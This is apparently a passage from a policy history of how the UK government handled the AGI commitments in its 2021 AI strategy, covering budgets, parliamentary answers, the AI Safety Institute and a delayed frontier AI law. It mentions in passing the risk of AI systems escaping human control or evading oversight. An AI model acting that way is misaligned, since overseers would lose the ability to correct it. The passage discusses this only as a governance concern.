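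A second disagreement is about whether a country can seek to be an AI "superpower" while being cautious about AGI. The longtermists who praised the strategy did not object to its main ambition. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected AI to bring Britain significant benefits, and Maas and colleagues wrote that monitoring AI could help innovation as well as resilience. Arguably, a country with leading laboratories and experts has more say in how the technology develops. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk brief relies on a related idea, that Britain would gain the credibility to lead other countries on extreme risks by first dealing with them at home.

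But a government that attracts AI companies by promising light regulation may hesitate to restrain them when restraint is needed. Computing power illustrates the difficulty. In the strategy, the government called access to it "a dominant trend in AI breakthroughs of the past decade". Karine Perset, the head of the OECD's AI observatory, told Tech Monitor that the United States was the only other country to address computing capacity in its AI strategy. *Future Proof* had proposed reserving computing power for safety and socially beneficial work. If the government instead supplied more of it to everyone, it would also help people build more powerful systems sooner. Perset said that almost every country was being "very commercial" about AI. Britain was therefore not unusual, but this kind of competition makes it harder for governments to be cautious.

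Decisions in which the two aims conflicted would be the useful evidence of which one the government put first. These would include whether ministers ever accepted less investment or slower development for the sake of safety, for example by imposing binding tests on a developer that opposed them, and how much public computing power went to safety research. If no such choice ever arose, the government's priority could not be determined from its record.

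The last disagreement is about whether attention to AGI displaces attention to current harms. It could in principle, because the Office for AI was small and ministers who would rather not regulate companies today may find it convenient to talk about a distant risk. But neither Farmer and Parker nor Drone Wars accused the strategy of this. They feared that the pursuit of economic growth would displace protection of the public, and the two passages on AGI were too short to give them much to object to.

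The two camps also wanted many of the same things. Maas and colleagues asked for outside audits, shared records of accidents and continuous checks on deployed systems. Farmer and Parker asked for audits, powers of inspection and more support for regulators to look ahead for new harms. Their priorities would start to conflict when a small team had to choose between measuring errors in benefit decisions and measuring the abilities of the newest models. Finding out whether AGI displaced other work would require comparing how officials divided staff, money and parliamentary time before and after it became prominent, and checking whether promised measures on existing harms slipped while work on advanced AI went ahead. Delay alone would not show displacement, because a government that wanted to keep regulation "to a minimum" already had a reason to delay.

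## What the government did about its AGI commitments

### The Spending Review

Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped that the Spending Review of 27 October 2021 would pay for the government's safety commitments. HM Treasury's *Autumn Budget and Spending Review 2021* (2021) planned to raise overall public spending on research and development from £14.8 billion that year to £20 billion in 2024-25, and made AI a priority alongside quantum computing, bioinformatics and space technology. DCMS received more than £50 million over three years for digital technologies, but this had to cover data policy, digital identities and a doubling of scholarships in AI and data. Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, had already announced £34 million for scholarships and research fellowships, as Times Higher Education reported in *Rishi Sunak unveils £34 million for AI research and bursaries* (2021).

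The Treasury tied none of this money to long-term AI safety. DCMS's settlement included £22 million over three years to refurbish public tennis courts. The experts and progress-tracking proposed in *Future Proof* would have cost less than a third of that over the same period.

The government may still have spent some money on AI safety, because a Spending Review lists only the larger or more popular items, and a department can pay a few officials to watch for new risks out of its ordinary budget. The review does show that ministers had no dedicated budget for AI safety, so nobody could later ask them to account for one.

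### The 2022 Action Plan

On 18 July 2022 the UK government published an AI Action Plan, its first progress report on the strategy. By then, the deadline for horizon scanning given in the printed version of the strategy had passed, while the one in the web version was two months away. The plan covers the AI assurance roadmap, the pilot of the AI Standards Hub, a transparency standard for public-sector algorithms, and £1 million for an international partnership on AI. It does not cover horizon scanning for AI safety, the Office for AI's assessment of long-term risks, or the work on catastrophic risks.

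The government had room for the three items it omitted, since it included an update to a map of English crops and the renewal of a purchasing scheme for public bodies. Secrecy might explain why it left out work with the intelligence agencies on catastrophic risks, but it is a poor explanation for the other two omissions, which were civilian tasks the government had announced publicly.

The safety commitments that depended on existing programmes did better. The government reported that the National Security and Investment Act was in operation, but listed it under investment and skills, as a way to protect security while keeping Britain "open for AI business". The Ministry of Defence had published its Defence AI Strategy in June 2022, about six months late, and it included the reference to existential risks that CLTR had welcomed. In the plan, the government also promised to strengthen academic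 work on "fundamental AI", which roughly corresponds to the commitment on AI theory, but did not connect this work with safety.

The government said it would update the plan every year and develop ways to measure progress. The only data it described were about the size of the British AI sector. It does not appear to have published a second edition of the plan, so regular progress reporting ended ten months into the ten-year strategy.

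### Horizon scanning in ministers' answers

Parliamentary answers are a better source for the missing work, since a minister who is asked about a subject has good reason to mention what the government has done. In February 2023 an MP asked what assessment the government had made of the safety of "human-level machine learning systems", and how it was supporting AI safety research. Paul Scully, a technology minister, cited no assessment in his reply, which appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. He wrote that the government's approach to regulation would "look for ways to ensure effective horizon scanning" of immediate and long-term risks. The government had promised seventeen months earlier to set up horizon scanning within six months.

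On safety research, Scully pointed to £8.5 million from the Arts and Humanities Research Council for "safe and ethical AI". The Action Plan had described an £8.5 million programme by the same council as research on AI ethics and regulation, run with the Ada Lovelace Institute to build public trust. That is not research on how to keep a human-level system under control. If it was the department's best example, the government was probably funding little or no alignment research at the time.

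Ministers kept describing horizon scanning as a future activity. In July 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was "accelerating" its work to establish central functions for horizon scanning and risk assessment, which would cover existential risks (Parallel Parliament, 2023). In February 2024 another minister still used the future tense, saying the new central AI risk function "will maintain a holistic view of risks" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The function evidently existed in some form by then, because the minister was answering a question about its register of risks.

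The National Risk Register of August 2023, the public version of the government's assessment of threats to the country, included AI. It classed AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency, and gave disinformation and reduced economic competitiveness as examples of harm. Civil servants had therefore begun to include AI in the ordinary system for managing national risks, but had not included the AGI risk described in the strategy.

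The answers suggest that the government missed its deadline for horizon scanning by well over a year and started again under a different policy. It may have carried out its assessment of long-term risks in private, but Scully did not mention it when asked directly about human-level systems, which was the natural occasion to do so.

### "Hypothetical" risks and the White Paper

While the safety work stalled, the government's plans for regulation moved away from AGI. DCMS's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), published on the same day as the Action Plan, proposed that regulators concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". They would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and try guidance or voluntary measures first. DCMS saw no need for a new law at that stage.

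Most people in government would have called AGI hypothetical in 2022, so on a literal reading the department was asking regulators to disregard the risk that ministers had said they took seriously ten months earlier. The two positions are compatible if central government was to study AGI while regulators dealt with existing products, but that division of labour works only if central government does study AGI.

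Regulating by use also makes it hard to deal with a dangerous system early. A regulator who waits for a specific use can assess AI that reads medical scans or drives a car, but danger from a system's general abilities may arise during training or testing, before anyone has sold the system for a particular purpose.

DCMS came close to discussing this problem when it named autonomy as one of two defining features of AI and wrote that a system could make decisions "without express intent or the ongoing control of a human". But it treated this mainly as a question of legal liability, and concluded that an identifiable person or company must always be responsible. One of its case studies, published four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, was about large language models. It listed their risks as privacy, security, harmful content and bias. In another example, a company building on such a model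 hesitated to offer legal, financial or medical advice because it was unsure what complying with the rules would cost.

The UK government's White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, was originally due in early 2022 and appeared on 29 March 2023. It kept the reliance on existing regulators and gave them principles without legal force. It also proposed central functions for risk assessment and horizon scanning, and gave existential risk from AGI as an example of an unlikely but very damaging risk to assess. This partly reversed the instruction about hypothetical risks. The proposal also in effect repeated the promise of horizon scanning made eighteen months earlier.

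### The turn of 2023

The government's approach changed much faster after the White Paper. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Scully replied coolly in April, in a second answer on Parallel Parliament. He mentioned doubts about some of the signatures and noted that the letter was not aimed specifically at the UK. But he pointed to the planned central risk function and a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks.

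The Taskforce had £100 million and was originally meant mainly to build up British capability. Scully wrote that it would do so in a way "aligned with the UK's values", using the looser of the word's two senses in the 2021 strategy. In June Sunak, by then Prime Minister, put Ian Hogarth in charge, an investor who had warned in the *Financial Times* that spring against a race to build "God-like AI". The Taskforce then turned towards safety research.

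Sunak also invited governments and AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a permanent body that would test such models. A Commons committee took evidence about the summit from Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise it, and the civil servant Emran Mian. The UK Parliament transcript describes the danger of powerful tools in the hands of people who "wish us harm", and "more catastrophic risks" from giving AI control over more of society and the economy. The strategy had made a similar distinction between bad actors and unsafe systems.

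*Future risks of frontier AI*, which the Government Office for Science prepared for the summit, noted the debate about when AGI might arrive but argued that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it. A "frontier" model, one of the most advanced of its time, could be dangerous "without being an AGI". This gave officials a more practical vocabulary than the strategy, in which the government had promised to monitor progress towards AGI without defining it. An institute can test whether a model helps people to make a biological weapon, or evades human control, without first settling what counts as AGI.

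### Was the 2021 strategy a cause?

None of the ministers and officials in these exchanges credited the AGI passages for the change. When Scully was asked about human-level AI in February 2023, the strategy's sentence would have been a good answer, but he cited the July 2022 policy paper instead. In July 2023 the minister in the Lords traced horizon scanning to the White Paper. Civil servants usually draft such answers, and they either did not remember the 2021 commitment or preferred not to draw attention to it.

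Jade Leung, who had contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof* while at OpenAI, later became AISI's chief technology officer and then the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. AISI also tracks progress in AI and employs technical experts inside government, both of which *Future Proof* had proposed before the strategy was published. These links between *Future Proof* and AISI do not depend on the strategy.

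Events abroad also suggest that the strategy did not play a large role. The United States announced its own AI safety institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit, though its 2021 commission on AI had concentrated on competition with China. ChatGPT and the public warnings that followed were enough to get the US government to act, even though it had made no comparable statement about AGI. The strategy's passages on AGI may have made it easier for British officials to act quickly when a Prime Minister became interested, but so far this is a guess.

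Within two and a half years of the strategy's launch, the government had closed both the Office for AI, which was responsible for delivering it, and the AI Council, which was supposed to hold the government to account. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former Prime Minister, had urged the government to dissolve the Council, which closed in June 2023, just as the Taskforce was becoming the main source of outside expertise. The Office for AI moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in February 2023, and by early 2024 the department had absorbed it into its general AI policy staff. Reorganisation explains both closures better than any dispute over AGI.

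The chair of a Lords committee soon told ministers at a parliamentary hearing that the government had perhaps paid too much attention to the most extreme dangers and too little to opportunities, the opposite of the longtermists' complaint. The committee wanted near-term risks to come first, though it also thought that catastrophic ones might need more work. An official had told peers at another parliamentary hearing that the government was trying to balance existing harms such as bias, longer-term safety, and the benefits of AI.

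### The promised law

The government still had no power to make a developer submit a model for testing. Sunak's government left AI legislation out of the November 2023 King's Speech, the annual list of planned bills. A Commons committee pointed this out to Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, at a hearing after the summit.

Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for companies that developed the most powerful models. On 26 July the new government set out its plans in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). The law would apply only to the few developers of these models, with a focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". It would also give AISI a basis in statute and a permanent duty to improve safety over the longer term. The government said it would "shortly" launch a consultation. The proposal was a stronger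 response to AGI risk than anything in the 2021 strategy, because it would have replaced studies with legal requirements.

The same statement commissioned Clifford to write a plan for growth through AI, and this part of the programme went ahead. In its response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the government promised more public computing power, a long-term strategy for it, and "AI Growth Zones" to attract data centres. It reported more than £25 billion of private investment in British data centres since July 2024. Clifford also recommended strengthening AISI, but "in a way that does not impede growth", as a peer summarised it in a debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute.

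By early 2026 the government had not introduced the promised law. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, complained in the Lords that eighteen months had passed without a consultation or a draft bill. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, replied that existing regulators already dealt with most AI systems and that the government did "not speculate on legislation" for future sessions (Parallel Parliament). When another peer asked on 22 January for a timetable for laws on AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), Lord Leong said for the government that it was taking a proportionate approach, and he promoted a £500 million programme to back British AI companies (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

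The delay to the law is fairly good evidence of the government's priorities. The law would have applied to a handful of companies, and ministers had said it would support growth by ending uncertainty. They still delayed it while spending money and political effort on attracting investment. The record does not show whether the main cause was pressure from companies, concern about relations with the United States or a crowded legislative programme.

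### What the Institute does and what ministers say

AISI's work comes closest to meeting the commitments of 2021. It studies whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons and whether autonomous systems could escape human control. In 2025 it also launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The fund was worth about £15 million, about 3% of the sum for backing British AI companies. The strategy had offered only general support for AI theory, so this was the first substantial public money for the problem of "non-aligned" AI.

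Ministers now use a standard sentence about AGI, saying that there is "considerable debate and uncertainty" but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously". Lloyd used it in November 2025 in an answer on national security (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and again in December when a peer asked about the risks of superintelligence (Parallel Parliament). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, used it in January 2026 in reply to a question about safety mechanisms for AGI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

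The sentence is more guarded than the firmest one in the strategy, because Lloyd and Narayan referred to the *possibility* of AGI rather than the *risk* of non-aligned AGI. But the rest of Narayan's answer is more specific than anything in the strategy. He named loss of control as a subject of AISI's research and said the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid AI progress", whereas in 2021 it had written only of "unforeseeable changes".

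Ministers have also switched from talking about alignment to talking about control. Asked in February 2026 how the department defined loss of control, Narayan referred to AI models "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is similar to what researchers mean by misalignment, but it describes a system's behaviour rather than its aims, and behaviour is easier to test. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers, found that both the current and previous governments had acknowledged the risk and supported efforts to reduce it.

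The strongest official warnings now come from outside ministers' offices. In the exchange with Clement-Jones and Lloyd, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath quoted AISI on the danger of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" and the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. Lloyd replied that the government took AISI's advice very seriously, but she still thought the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use. Hunt had already gone further on 29 January 2026, when he opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI with support from the campaign group ControlAI (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

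Lloyd also told peers that AISI had found a sharp rise in AI capabilities over the previous eighteen months and thought continued growth almost certain. The government now has the closer monitoring it promised in 2021, and the results are alarming enough that peers have cited them to ministers. But without the promised law, AISI depends on developers' cooperation for access to their models, and it cannot stop a company from releasing a model that fails its tests.
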